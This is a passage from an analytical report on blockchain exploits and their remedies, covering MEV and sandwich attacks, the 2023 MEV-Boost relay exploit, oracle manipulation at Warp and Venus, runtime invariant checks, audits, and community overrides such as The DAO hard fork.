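Daian and colleagues introduced the term MEV, in which the M stood for "miner". They watched bots compete for arbitrage by repeatedly raising the fees they offered, and found more than $6 million of revenue from one easily measured kind of trade. They worried mostly about the security of the blockchain, because a miner could profit by rewriting past blocks if those blocks contained enough revenue of this kind. In one block, a single trade earned 101.6 ether, when the standard reward for making a block was 3 ether.

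Qin, Zhou and Gervais (2021) made the first large measurement of profit from transaction ordering in *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value*. They found $540.54 million of profit between December 2018 and August 2021, about half of it from arbitrage. The largest single case was worth $4.1 million, more than 600 times the block reward. They calculated that a miner with a tenth of the network's computing power would profit from rewriting the chain to capture any opportunity worth more than four times the reward.

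Qin, Zhou and Gervais also wrote a program that copied other people's profitable transactions without analyzing how they worked, by replacing the recipient's address with its own. Run on past data, it would have earned about $35 million. It could have copied one of the bZx attacks of 2020, so a bot might have taken the profit before the attacker did.

Later studies cover only parts of the market, and none gives a full current total. Mancino and Sevim cite a figure of $233.8 million for arbitrage between Ethereum's pools and ordinary exchanges over 19 months. In *No Place to Hide* (2026), Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues searched for sandwiches on six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026. They found 28 million on Solana, which earned $345 million after fees.

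Heimbach and colleagues also counted 1.79 million sandwiches of trades in Ethereum's public queue, but that number depends heavily on the rule for telling sandwich bots from busy traders. They required sandwiches to make up at least a quarter of a bot's trading. Raising that threshold to a third would cut the count to 0.76 million, mainly because it would exclude the most active bot.

Dollar figures can be even less reliable. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, published by Flashbots, a company that runs much of the infrastructure for this trade, covers a 30-day period in early 2026. A widely used tracker had reported $4.7 million of sandwich profits on Ethereum, but three trades in nearly worthless tokens accounted for about 99 per cent of that. In one of them, the tracker recorded a $1.79 million loss for a user who had spent $1.44.

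Without those three trades, the tracker's figures imply that users lost roughly $1.3 million that month and that the bots kept only about $50,000. The bots spent about $1.4 million on network fees and payments to the people who make blocks. If those numbers are right, competition makes the bots pay out nearly all the money. Flashbots has an interest in making the problem look small, though anyone can check the three trades.

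The table puts the estimates on a monthly basis. They use different methods, so only large differences mean much.

| Source of profit | Period | Total | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage between Ethereum pools | Dec 2018 to Aug 2021 | $277m | $8.7m |
| Sandwiches on Ethereum | Dec 2018 to Aug 2021 | $174m | $5.4m |
| Liquidations on Ethereum | 28 months to Aug 2021 | $89m | $3.2m |
| Arbitrage between Ethereum pools and ordinary exchanges | Aug 2023 to Mar 2025 | $234m | $12.3m |
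| Sandwiches on Solana | July 2023 to June 2026 | $345m | $9.6m |
| Sandwiches on Ethereum (users' losses) | 30 days in early 2026 | $1.3m | $1.3m |

### Useful work or a tax?

DeFi depends on arbitrageurs to keep pool prices accurate and on liquidators to keep loans safe, and someone has to pay them for this work. Suppose news raises a coin's market price from 2,000 to 2,205 dollars. An arbitrageur can pay the pool 10,000 dollars for 4.76 coins that are now worth 10,500, and this trade raises the pool's price to 2,205 dollars. The 500-dollar profit comes from the pool's depositors, who might consider it a fair charge for an accurate price.

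It is hard to make the same case for a sandwich. In the example above, the pool's price ends at 2,185 dollars, when it would have been 2,205 without the bot. No loan becomes safer, and the user gets fewer coins, in effect paying a tax to the bot. Competition for the useful trades also harms bystanders. Mancino and Sevim list congestion from bots' failed transactions and higher fees for everyone else.

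Whether any of this is specification gaming depends on what the designers intended. Ethereum's rules let the block's maker choose the order of transactions, and Buterin knew about the risk before the launch. The rules don't require a neutral order, such as first come, first served, though a user might reasonably expect one. So a validator who sells the best position in a block defeats no stated purpose, however unfair it may seem.

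The user's minimum is a better candidate. It lets her trade go through even if the price changes slightly while she waits, and it serves as a proxy for a fair price. A sandwich bot can push the price until she gets barely more than the minimum, which satisfies her condition but defeats its purpose. The bot doesn't need a stolen key or a coding error, so the rule is at fault by the tests set out earlier. She did sign a transaction accepting that price, but only as the worst case, which the bot then deliberately caused.

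### MEV-Boost and the bots that lost $25 million

Finding profitable orderings takes specialist software, which favours large validators over someone running a single machine at home. Blockworks' *Ethereum Is Not Under Attack* cites a warning from the Ethereum Foundation that this could concentrate validation among fewer operators. Flashbots built MEV-Boost to address this problem. It came into use in September 2022 and lets any validator, large or small, sell the job of filling its block.

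Specialist builders assemble complete blocks and bid for the validator's turn to add a block to the chain. The validator must accept a bid before seeing the block's contents, because otherwise it could copy the builder's profitable trades and keep the money. A go-between called a relay therefore holds the contents, shows the validator a summary, and releases the rest once the validator has signed the summary.

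MEV-Boost succeeded in sharing the money. Within two months, more than 85 per cent of Ethereum's blocks came from separate builders, and validators received about 90 per cent of the profits, according to research that Mancino and Sevim summarise. But MEV-Boost was not designed to stop sandwich attacks, and it moved the concentration from validators to builders. Three builders made about 80 per cent of blocks between October 2023 and March 2024, and another study found that two made over 85 per cent. Relays were also concentrated. Flashbots' own relay once had nearly 81 per cent of the market, and people worried about censorship because the company complied with US sanctions on Tornado Cash.

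In April 2023 two brothers who ran a validator, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, used MEV-Boost to take money from sandwich bots. They offered trades that the bots tried to surround with their own, and a builder put the bots' transactions into a block for the brothers' validator. The relay was meant to keep the contents secret until the validator had committed to that block, but it checked for the validator's signature without checking that the signature was binding. The brothers saw the contents early and rearranged them so that the bots lost money.

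The IRS's *Two brothers arrested for attacking the Ethereum blockchain and stealing $25 million* quotes prosecutors saying the operation took 12 seconds. Flashbots' *Post mortem* puts the loss lower, at about $20 million.

Unlike Ethereum's ordering rule, MEV-Boost had a stated purpose, and the relay used a signature as a proxy for a commitment. A judge who acquitted the brothers in November 2026 wrote that they may have "frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost's design (Toon, 2026, *Code is Law*). Still, one more check would have stopped them without changing what the relay was supposed to do, so the case counts as a programming error under the earlier tests.

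Relay operators began installing a fix less than five hours after the first public report. It requires relays to publish a block successfully before they release its contents to the validator. This made relays slower, and Flashbots' *Note on increased number of forked blocks/missed slots* (2023) reported more competing versions of blocks, only one of which the network can keep. Paradigm's *Time, slots, and the ordering of events in Ethereum Proof-of-Stake* attributes a brief period of instability on 6 April to the patches combined with existing network delays and validators' own strategies.

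### Hiding the trade

The most widely used remedy is private submission, in which a user's wallet sends her transaction directly to builders so it never enters the public queue. Heimbach and colleagues found that the share of Ethereum trades sent through the public queue fell from 60 per cent in mid-2023 to under 20 per cent by mid-2026.

Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*, followed 36,205 users after their first sandwich attack, and 37 per cent began submitting transactions privately within 60 days. Among users who had been attacked seven times, the share was 54 per cent. The size of the loss made almost no difference to whether users switched. Some would probably have switched anyway, since the private share of all Ethereum transactions rose from about 32 to 50 per cent during the study.

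Private submission seems to protect people. Among trades made in the last two months of 2024, Mancino and Rezzoli confirmed 123,030 public victims and 3,126 private ones, although private trades were more than twice as common. That is roughly one public trade in 30 and one private trade in 2,800. Part of the gap may arise because professional traders, who are harder to sandwich, use private submission more.

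The protection depends on the people who can still see the order. Many private orders pass through order-flow auctions, which show them to outside traders who bid for the place directly behind an order. The user gets part of the proceeds. The auctions reject sandwiches, so a bot that manages one here does defeat a stated purpose. Heimbach and colleagues linked two-thirds of the victims of successful private sandwiches to at least one such auction, though this doesn't prove that the auction leaked the orders. They found no builder with a suspicious share of the attacks.

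Heimbach and colleagues counted 30,607 private sandwiches on Ethereum and attribute them all to seven bots with a single owner, who made about $255,000 after fees in three years. Mancino and Rezzoli found profits of about $294,000 in two months. Their figure is probably higher because Heimbach and colleagues left out bots that mainly attack public trades and only occasionally catch a private one.

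Some blockchains have no public queue. On many rollups, which are cheaper networks that settle their accounts on Ethereum, users send transactions to a single operator who decides the order. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) found no sustained or economically meaningful sandwiching on the rollups it examined. But users have to trust the operator, and bots are still active. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) explains that because the bots can't see pending transactions, they send streams of speculative ones in the hope that some will find a price gap. In early 2025, such bots used over half of the computing capacity on two large rollups, Base and Optimism, and paid less than a quarter of the fees.

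Solana has no public queue either, yet it had by far the most sandwich attacks. It forwards each transaction to several upcoming block makers, and Heimbach and colleagues found that a small group of validators accounted for a disproportionate share of the early attacks. From 2025 the victims clustered around particular trading applications instead. Removing the public queue evidently doesn't prevent sandwich attacks if someone along the private route can use or pass on what they see.

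### Changing the order itself

A blockchain could also require its block makers to process transactions in order of arrival. Tron does this while keeping its queue public, and claims to prevent about 98 per cent of front-running. But Heimbach and colleagues found 38,567 sandwich attacks there. The bots responsible apparently saw a trade and got their own transaction to the block maker faster, rather than competing on fees as bots do on Ethereum.

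Batch auctions are meant to make order irrelevant by giving everyone in a group the same price. If two people each spend 10,000 dollars in the example pool, the first receives 4.76 coins and the second 4.33. In a batch, both would receive 4.55. A bot that bought and sold in the same batch would gain nothing, because it would get the same price both ways. But whoever runs the auction still decides which orders go into which batch, so they would take over some of the block maker's power.

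Encrypting pending transactions is another option. Users would submit sealed orders, and nobody could open them until the network had fixed their sequence. Bots could no longer read a trade and jump in front of it, but they could still guess, as they do on rollups. Heimbach and colleagues found some sandwiches on Base that relied on victims behaving predictably. Somebody also has to keep the orders sealed until the sequence is final, a job similar to the one MEV-Boost's relay had in April 2023.

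These two ideas have far less evidence behind them than private submission does, and the case for them still rests more on reasoning than on results from large markets. According to Mancino and Sevim, people proposed both in Ethereum's early years, but few adopted them because the necessary infrastructure barely existed.

Ethereum's developers are writing the separation of builders and validators into the blockchain's own rules, so that it no longer depends on outside software such as MEV-Boost. The change is part of an upgrade called Glamsterdam. *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (Chowdhary, 2026) gave 26 October as the launch date on a test network called Hoodi. That date passed, and in late November developers chose 15 December instead, with no date yet for the main network, according to *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (EconoTimes,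 2026).

The upgrade should reduce the need to trust relays. It won't stop sandwich attacks by itself, because builders will still choose the order of transactions, and there is no obvious reason it would make the few dominant builders lose their position. After the 2023 incident, Flashbots warned that a built-in version might have variants of the relay's weaknesses.

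## Which changes to the rules worked?

Designers have responded to these exploits by averaging prices, capping loans, delaying votes and cancelling transactions that break a stated condition. Each change removes an assumption that had failed, but most have drawbacks for honest users. Researchers have tested a few of these defences against dozens of past attacks, while the evidence for the rest is little more than an argument and a handful of incidents.

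### Slower prices and second sources

An averaged price stops the simplest flash-loan attacks, but the lender still relies on other traders to correct a distorted price before the average catches up, and they may not do so in time. *ACon²* (2022), a proposal for a more robust oracle, attributes a loss at the lending protocol Inverse Finance to too short an averaging period. It also cites research showing that manipulators can cut their costs by colluding with the people who make blocks, even when the period is long. *Ormer* (2024), another oracle proposal, cites several studies that found averages less resistant to manipulation than expected.

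*Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* (2025) points out that a longer averaging period makes manipulation more expensive but the price less current. An outdated price can be profitable even if nobody manipulates it. Suppose a coin falls from 2,000 to 1,400 dollars and a lender uses a half-hour average. Ten minutes later, the average is still 1,800 dollars. If the lender allows loans of up to 80 per cent of the average price, it will lend 1,440 dollars against a coin worth 1,400, so anyone can profit by buying coins, pledging them and never repaying the loan.

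Xiong and colleagues combined an average with a circuit breaker, a rule that halts activity when a price moves too sharply. In their simulation, these defences reduced the price shift caused by an attack from 55.56 per cent to less than 5 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because real attackers would study the defences first.

Many lenders also compare two price sources and reject a price when the sources disagree, but this protects only the assets the check covers. The trading protocol WOOFi checked its prices against Chainlink's, but according to the security company Cyfrin, the check didn't cover the WOO token, and an attacker exploited the gap. *ACon²* adds that Chainlink's operators have little reason to supply prices for minor coins, which are often the easiest to manipulate.

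Some developers don't use a safer price even when one is available. Uniswap offers other contracts an averaged price, but reading it costs more in network fees. *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers therefore tend to calculate the current price from the pool's reserves. The protocol Deus Finance had been audited at least once when it lost $3.1 million by doing this.

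### Warp Finance's half-repaired formula

Warp Finance, a lending protocol, used averaged prices and still lost $7.7 million in December 2020. It accepted shares in Uniswap pools as collateral, so it needed a value for a share. Cao, Zou and Cheng (2021), in *Flashot*, give the formula it used. For a pool of dollars and coins, it amounts to

value of one share = (x + y · p) / S

where x and y are the dollars and coins in the pool, p is the averaged price of a coin and S is the number of shares. The average made p hard to move. But x and y were the reserves at that instant, which a flash loan could move as easily as before.

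With 200,000 dollars and 100 coins in the earlier pool and p at 2,000 dollars, the formula values all the shares together at 400,000 dollars. If somebody buys 80 coins, the pool then holds 20 coins and a million dollars, and the formula gives 1,000,000 + 20 × 2,000 = 1,040,000 dollars. The shares appear to be worth 2.6 times as much, although p hasn't changed. The formula's value falls back to 400,000 dollars once the buyer sells the coins back.

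A safer formula uses k, the product of the reserves, because trades don't change it. When a pool's price matches an outside price p, the pool holds √(kp) dollars and coins worth the same amount, so all its shares are worth 2√(kp). In the example that comes to 400,000 dollars, whatever the latest trader has done to the reserves.

By the earlier tests, the Warp exploit was specification gaming, because the code computed what its designers had chosen and better programming wouldn't have helped. Cao and colleagues instead call Warp's formula a calculation bug. The designers had protected the input that people were worried about but trusted another input to the formula.

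They could have learned from Cheese Bank, which had lost $3.3 million six weeks earlier when an attacker changed the amount of a token in a pool. Other protocols were slow to learn the lesson even after Warp. In February 2022, OtterSec's *The $200m bluff* described a similar flaw in a price feed for pool shares on Solana. The flaw put five lending protocols with a total of about $570 million at risk, and OtterSec reported it to all of them.

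Warp then paid for a 36-hour review of its repairs. n-Var's *WARP Review* found the new formula sound but the averaging faulty. A price request from a contract updated only one of a pair of prices, and an average meant to cover an hour could cover a day if nobody had updated it. Warp switched to Chainlink's prices. n-Var then found that the new version mispriced pools whose tokens used different units, and that Warp's owner could set any price and drain the funds. Warp corrected the units and removed the owner's power to change price sources, which presumably also made a broken source harder to replace.

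### Caps on thinly traded collateral

Even a well-made price average can't protect a lender if one borrower can dominate the market for a token. A cap limits how much of the token the lender will accept, or how much it will lend against it.

In the small pool, a trader could buy 20 coins for 50,000 dollars and borrow the full 50,000 against them at the inflated price. Suppose the lender accepts only 10 coins as collateral. Buying them costs about 22,200 dollars and raises the price to about 2,470, so she can borrow roughly 19,750. If she kept the loan and abandoned the coins, she would lose nearly 2,500 dollars. If the lender allows loans of up to a fraction L of the collateral's recorded value, this trade loses money whenever the lender accepts less than a fraction 1 − L of the coins in the pool.

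The calculation assumes that she buys all her coins at once. If she buys them slowly at ordinary prices, she pays less and can spend the difference on pushing up the price. A cap on tokens also doesn't limit the loss in dollars, so a cap on the loan itself is safer. At Nostra, where the recorded price was thousands of times too high, a small number of tokens would have supported a large loan.

Venus, a lending protocol on BNB Chain, capped deposits of a thinly traded token called THE at 14.5 million. An attacker spent nine months collecting 84 per cent of that amount, according to Rekt News' *Venus Protocol* (2026). In March 2026 the attacker got round the cap by sending tokens to the contract in a way it didn't count as a deposit. Venus Protocol's *THE Market Incident Post-Mortem* (2026) reports that 53.2 million tokens ended up as collateral, 3.67 times the cap. The attacker borrowed about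 $14.9 million against them, leaving Venus with just over $2 million of bad debt.

Venus also compared two price feeds. Rekt News reports that this check rejected the rising price for about 37 minutes, until the feeds converged. The check could catch a faulty feed, but not a price that somebody had driven up everywhere, as also happened at Mango Markets. Liquidation still left $2.15 million of debt, although BlockSec counted 254 bots competing across 8,048 transactions to close the position.

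The cap would presumably have made the loss much smaller if it had worked. The attacker bypassed it through a known weakness in lending protocols built on Compound's code, according to The Block's *Venus Protocol left with roughly $2M in bad debt after exploit manipulates* (2026). Venus had dismissed an audit finding, and a similar exploit had cost it $717,000 a year earlier.

### Snapshots and timelocks for votes

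Since Beanstalk, many protocols have counted votes from a snapshot of the tokens people held in an earlier block. This defeats flash loans because they can't last from one block to the next. It doesn't stop anyone from buying votes outright before the snapshot, as the attacker at BonkDAO did.

So some protocols also require people to hold or lock their tokens for some time before voting. In *Balancing Security and Liquidity*, Wango, Pu and colleagues (2025) describe how members of Curve, a trading protocol, lock tokens for up to four years and get more votes for longer locks. They report no successful flash-loan attack on Curve's governance, though a plain snapshot would have prevented those too. The system gives newcomers little say and can give old members too much power. Wango and colleagues also write that a two-day wait at Compound reduced takeovers, but they give no figures.

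A timelock gives people a chance to respond after a bad proposal passes, but only if somebody is watching and nobody can skip the delay. Term Labs' attacker used the vote to cancel the delay. At the payments protocol UPCX, the delays applied to withdrawals and proposals but not to administrators. In April 2025, according to Wango and colleagues, an attacker who had taken over an administrator's wallet removed the withdrawal delay and stole $70 million.

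Timelocks slow down rescuers as well. Warp eventually recovered about 75 per cent of its loss by liquidating the attacker's position, but it couldn't do this immediately because changes to its administrator's powers had to wait two days, according to an analyst quoted in The Block's *DeFi protocol Warp Finance says it has recovered 75% of stolen funds* (2020). The wait did little harm there because the collateral stayed in place. At Moonwell, a five-day timelock prevented the normal vote from correcting a wrong price while borrowers were losing collateral.

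### Checks that cancel a transaction

An invariant is a condition that should always hold at some point in a program. Programmers can write one into a smart contract as a runtime check, such as "no withdrawal may exceed this amount". If a transaction breaks the condition, it fails, and atomicity undoes all its other steps. Designers don't have to foresee how somebody might attack, as long as they can describe a result that should never happen.

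The best test of this idea is *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It covers 27 Ethereum exploits from February 2020 to August 2022, each with losses above $300,000, and the 42 contracts involved. Seventeen of the exploits used flash loans. The researchers collected 23 kinds of check from auditors, research papers and existing protocols, and wrote a program that set each contract's limits from the first 70 per cent of its past transactions. They then ran the checks on the remaining 30 per cent and on the attack.

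They also asked whether an attacker who knew about a check could get round it, an essential question for a public program. The table shows some of the results. "Still blocked" counts exploits that would earn nothing even if the attacker adapted. "False alarms" is the average share of ordinary transactions that a check would have cancelled.

| Check | Exploits blocked (of 27) | Still blocked | False alarms |
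|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the computing budget a call starts with | 18 | 0 | 2.4% |
| Limit on the values used in a transfer | 18 | 12 | 1.6% |
| Limit on the amount withdrawn at once | 17 | 12 | 0.4% |
| Only users may call the contract, not other programs | 15 | 15 | 0.2% |
| Key steps may not share a block | 11 | 10 | 0% |
| Limit on total borrowing | 6 | 3 | 12.6% |
| Price must stay within its past range | 5 | 3 | 22.3% |
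| Best combination with few false alarms | 20 | 18 | 0.28% |
| Best combination overall | 23 | 20 | 3.99% |

The check on computing budgets blocked as many exploits as any other, but almost every attacker could have evaded it by changing one number. A limit on withdrawals is harder to evade. In the Harvest theft of October 2020, each round of the attack took out only about 0.6 per cent more than it had put in, so the attacker had to move some $50 million at a time to cover the cost of distorting the price. An ordinary customer who reaches the limit can usually split a withdrawal into several parts.

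Limiting prices to their past range worked badly, although price manipulation caused eight of the 27 exploits. Prices and total borrowing drift over time, so limits based on past values soon block honest users. Barring other programs from calling the contract raised few false alarms, but it stops users from combining services, and those it blocked had no easy way around it.

The two combinations would probably do somewhat worse in practice, because Chen and colleagues chose them for their results on these same 27 exploits. The sample also includes stolen keys and programming errors, so the results don't measure defences against gaming alone. But two transactions that the researchers first counted as false alarms turned out to be unreported exploits. The checks added less than 0.7 per cent to network fees in the four contracts they measured.

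The withdrawal limit in the table applies to each call. A rate limit counts withdrawals over an hour or a day, so it would also slow down a thief who took the money in small pieces. Drift's attackers emptied its vaults in about twelve minutes, and a daily limit might have kept most of the money there, unless the attackers had used their control to remove the limit first. The drawback is that depositors couldn't all leave quickly when they had good reason to. A rate limit seems a sensible defence, but Chen and colleagues' results for single withdrawals don't show how well it works.

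Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, report that 28 checks stopped all 28 of the past attacks they were written for. They wrote each check by hand after studying the attack, with up to eight hours per case, and failed to write one for another 25 attacks. The result shows that a single check would often have been enough to stop an attack, but not that anyone would have thought of it beforehand. Three existing tools that generate such checks found only two of the 28 between them.

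They also reran 108,637 earlier transactions with the checks in place, and 98.3 per cent went through as before. But two contracts supplied 93 per cent of those transactions and had almost no failures. Among the rest, the checks changed the outcome of about 19 per cent. Some of the cancelled transactions were earlier exploits or misuse, but nearly two-thirds of all affected transactions were legitimate. At Inverse Finance, a rule that a price must stay within 10 per cent of a reference value would have disrupted 41 of 49 earlier price readings.

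### What a proof can and can't establish

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program satisfies a written property for every input and every state it can reach, whereas testing tries only some inputs. If a team proves that its lending contract never pays out more than 80 per cent of the reported value of the collateral, no rounding error or unusual sequence of steps can make it exceed that limit, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

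The same property could have held at Mango Markets throughout the attack. In the notation used earlier, the proof covers P(Ĝ), the property at the reported price, while the savers needed P(G), the property at the price the collateral would actually sell for. The team could add "the reported price is accurate" to the specification, but that is a fact about markets, so the proof would have to assume it. Verification checks the code against the specification, so it can't show that the specification itself serves its purpose.

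A flash lender's purpose is easier to write as a rule. It must have its money back by the end of each transaction, and a programmer can state almost exactly that. People have also looked for a property that would suit every contract. Zhang and colleagues discuss Vultron, a tool that checks that the total balance of an asset doesn't change. This rule works well for plain transfers, but a lending market handles several assets at once, and its total for each one changes constantly.

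A proof can also miss ordinary errors if nobody has specified the property they break. According to Zhang and colleagues, Compound lost more than $80 million to a faulty calculation that nine rounds of auditing and formal verification had missed.

### Tools, auditors and bounties

Automated tools search code for known kinds of mistake. *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, 2023) tested five of them on contracts from 127 attacks that had cost $2.3 billion. The tools could have prevented 11 attacks, which had cost $149 million, and all 11 involved reentrancy. None of the five checked for price manipulation, which contributed to 29 attacks.

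Chaliasos and colleagues estimate that tools that rely on a person to supply the intended properties could have prevented 47 attacks. These seem to be all the attacks in two categories, 42 with missing logic or checks and five with logic errors, so the estimate assumes that someone would have supplied the right property each time.

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after studying 385 exploitable bugs from 2021 and 2022. About 80 per cent were of kinds that none of 37 existing methods could detect, even if every method worked perfectly. These methods rely on general signs of trouble, but finding many of the bugs requires knowing what the contract is for. Both studies predate the AI agents that now search contracts for exploits.

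Human auditors can ask what a contract is for, but they miss a lot too. Most of the bugs Zhang and colleagues studied came from audit contests, in which independent auditors compete for prizes before a project launches. In more than half the cases, only one auditor found the bug. For price manipulation the share was 75 per cent, though that figure is based on just 16 bugs.

Among the bugs that tools couldn't detect, price manipulation made up 6 per cent of those from the contests but 34 per cent of those that people found in live contracts. For accounting errors, the figures were 27 and 9 per cent. This is probably because auditors catch many accounting errors before launch but miss more price problems. In *So you want to use a price oracle*, samczsun (2020) had similarly noticed that developers knew about reentrancy, and exploits based on it had fallen, but they seldom considered price manipulation.

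Thefts from audited protocols such as Deus and Compound show that an audit doesn't guarantee a protocol is safe. But they aren't evidence that audits are useless, because lists of thefts leave out the ones that audits prevented. The contests alone turned up 341 bugs that outsiders could have exploited for money, and paid about $6.7 million in prizes.

Bug bounties pay people who report a weakness in a live contract instead of exploiting it. In the first half of 2022, Zhang and colleagues counted 16 bounties worth $14 million, $10 million of which went to a single report, and 28 attacks that cost $265 million. Nobody knows how much the 16 reported bugs would have cost if exploited, so these figures don't show whether bounties are worth the money. But the rewards can be small compared with what an attacker could gain. Zhang and colleagues earned $102,660 for 15 bugs that put up to $22.5 million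 at risk, or less than half a cent per dollar.

Some researchers warn projects without waiting for a bounty. In April 2022 the auditing company ChainSecurity privately told Curve and several other projects about a price that attackers could distort. The company published *Curve LP Oracle Manipulation* (2022) in October, after all the teams had secured their projects.

### Which defences have the best evidence?

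The changes with the most certain results each address a narrow problem. Voting snapshots exclude votes borrowed for a single transaction, and price averages exclude prices that last for a single transaction. Both protections follow from how a blockchain works, as long as programmers implement them correctly. A formal proof is just as certain about the property it covers, but it gives little protection if that property is the wrong one.

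Runtime checks come next and have the best experimental record. Chen and colleagues tested a combination of checks that raised few alarms, and it would still have stopped two-thirds of the exploits they studied after the attackers had adapted. That is a strong result, though it comes from replaying past transactions rather than protecting a live protocol.

Audits rank third. They clearly find expensive mistakes, but the evidence for them is weakest on price manipulation, the most common form of gaming in these samples. Caps rank fourth. A limit on total borrowing blocked only six of the 27 exploits and raised many false alarms, and at Venus the attacker bypassed the cap. The older automated tools rank lower still as a defence against gaming, because they failed when researchers tested them properly.

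Timelocks, long holding periods, daily withdrawal limits and second price feeds plausibly help, but there is little evidence that they do. Bounties get individual bugs fixed, but there is also little evidence that they reduce total losses. Better evidence would have to come from comparing live protocols that adopted a defence with similar ones that didn't. Even those comparisons would be hard to interpret, because careful teams tend to adopt several defences at once and attackers can choose the protocols that have none.

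## When did people have to overrule the code?

Averaged prices, timelocks and runtime checks all rely on code written in advance. If they fail, a payout stands unless people overrule the code by stopping a blockchain, freezing an account or rewriting a balance. Ethereum's users first did this on a large scale in 2016, and the decision split them into two communities.

### The DAO

The DAO was a venture capital fund without managers. Investors bought tokens with ether and voted on which projects to back, while a smart contract held the money. The fund raised more than $150 million in May 2016, according to Morris (2016). Under its terms, which the Atlanta Fed quotes, nothing could add "obligations or guarantees beyond those set forth in The DAO's code".

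A member who disagreed with the others could split off and take her share of the ether into a new fund, called a child DAO. On 17 June an attacker began a split, then began it again before the contract had finished the first one. Buterin (2016) explained that day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* that this let the attacker collect the same ether many times in a single transaction. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $60 million, into a child DAO, which was about a third of the fund's ether.

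Someone claiming to be the attacker then published an open letter, which Morris quotes, saying they had examined the code, found a "feature" that rewarded splitting, and "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether". Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) nearly agreed. It expressed doubt that the word "hack" applied, because the code was the only written description of what The DAO was supposed to do.

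That seems too generous to the attacker. Nobody needs a written specification to know that a member who leaves a fund should get her share only once. By the tests set out earlier, this was a programming error (an early case of reentrancy), not specification gaming. But the missing specification mattered in the weeks that followed, because the only document everyone had accepted gave the code precedence.

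The attacker couldn't withdraw anything from the child DAO for about 27 days. Volunteers used the time to exploit the same flaw themselves, and on 21 June they moved about 8.1 million ether, most of what was left, into contracts they controlled. They could also have used the flaw against the attacker's child DAO. But the attacker could have responded the same way, and BitMEX's *Revisiting "The DAO"* explains that the money might then have stayed locked until one side gave up.

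The alternative was to change Ethereum. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) describes a hectic week in which some people called for an immediate hard fork and others doubted that there was anything to fix. By mid-July the developers had a fork ready. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that "no decision is the right one" and that no single organisation could make it. The developers would consult Carbonvote, a website where people voted with their ether, and use the result as the default setting in Geth, the Foundation's Ethereum software, so anyone who installed the update without changing that setting would follow the winning side.

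Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* puts support for the fork at 87 per cent. On 20 July, five days after Wilcke's post, the new rules moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the volunteers' contracts into a recovery contract, where investors could claim one ether for every 100 DAO tokens. Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) reports that about 85 per cent of miners followed the change.

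### Two Ethereums

Some of the dissenters kept running the old rules under the name Ethereum Classic. On their blockchain, the transfer to the recovery contract never happened. Everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same amount on each chain, as Buterin (2016) told users in *Onward from the Hard Fork*. The Foundation put its resources into the new chain.

Supporters of the fork mostly argued for restitution. The ether had not yet left the attacker's child DAO, its owners were easy to identify, and returning it did not affect any other balance. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann later argued in *All smart contracts are ambiguous* (2019) that a program has no meaning until a community agrees on what its programming language means, and that reaching this agreement is a social process. If he is right, the code's authority had always come from the people running Ethereum,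 who could also withdraw it.

One could accept all of that and still oppose the fork. Promises also depend on social agreement, and breaking them does damage even when people have the power to do it. The supporters of Ethereum Classic wrote in their declaration of independence that they wanted a blockchain "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". In their view, a majority that can edit the ledger for a good cause can also edit it for a bad one. The DAO's investors had also agreed to terms that made the code final, and other people now had to change their software because those investors regretted the agreement.

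Critics also objected to the procedure. Buterin had earlier called Carbonvote an informal way to gauge opinion, and an opinion piece in Bitcoin Magazine accused the Foundation and the core developers of pushing their own agenda. The writer did not suspect bad faith, but objected that the system depended on the developers' good faith and that everyone now knew it. That objection is hard to answer, since a vote held in a few days on an improvised website would be a poor way to settle even a small question. Defenders could only reply, as Wilcke did, that a slower decision would have come too late.

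### One bug, several rescues

The theft from Balancer in November 2025 was much less divisive. The same attack drew different responses on different blockchains, which allows a rough comparison of methods. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes several of these responses.

Balancer's team paused its newer pools. Nobody could stop the theft from the older ones, because the power to pause them had expired on a fixed date. The designers had wanted those pools to become unchangeable eventually.

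On the Sonic blockchain, the operators froze the suspected addresses within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers but not every way of authorising a transfer, and the attacker still moved 78.5 per cent of the money out. At StakeWise, a protocol whose tokens the attacker had taken, a group of seven parties held an emergency power to destroy those tokens in the attacker's wallet and issue new ones to an address that StakeWise's DAO controlled. They used it to recover $20.7 million without touching anyone else's account.

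The board that ran Gnosis Chain's bridge to other blockchains stopped major tokens from leaving the chain, and a temporary rule change froze the stolen funds. About a month later, the community approved a hard fork that recovered $9.4 million. The fork resembled Ethereum's in 2016, but the freeze had removed most of the time pressure.

Afterwards Gnosis began consulting its members on when to intervene again. Its co-founder Friederike Ernst listed possible criteria in January 2026, including the type of exploit, whether it was new, what the protocol had promised about its security, and the share of the blockchain's total deposits affected. Elem and Talmon urged Gnosis to publish thresholds before the next incident. That would at least make the rescuers' decisions easier to predict, though attackers could also use the thresholds to keep their thefts small enough to avoid intervention.

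### Halts, bargains and a cancelled price

The attacker who won the Neutron vote in September 2026 tried to move the proceeds through several networks. Neutron's operators paused their blockchain and trapped about $5 million. The validators of the neighbouring Cosmos Hub then also stopped theirs, although nobody had exploited it. They did so because the attacker held more than $2.2 million there in ATOM, the Hub's currency. Toon reports that the Hub stayed offline for just over 24 hours, so every other user had to wait.

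During the halt, validators arranged to move the attacker's ATOM to a wallet that several validator companies controlled jointly. White puts the amount at about 1.73 million ATOM, while Toon gives 1.2 million. By either figure, the two halts kept the attacker from getting about four-fifths of the $9.5 million.

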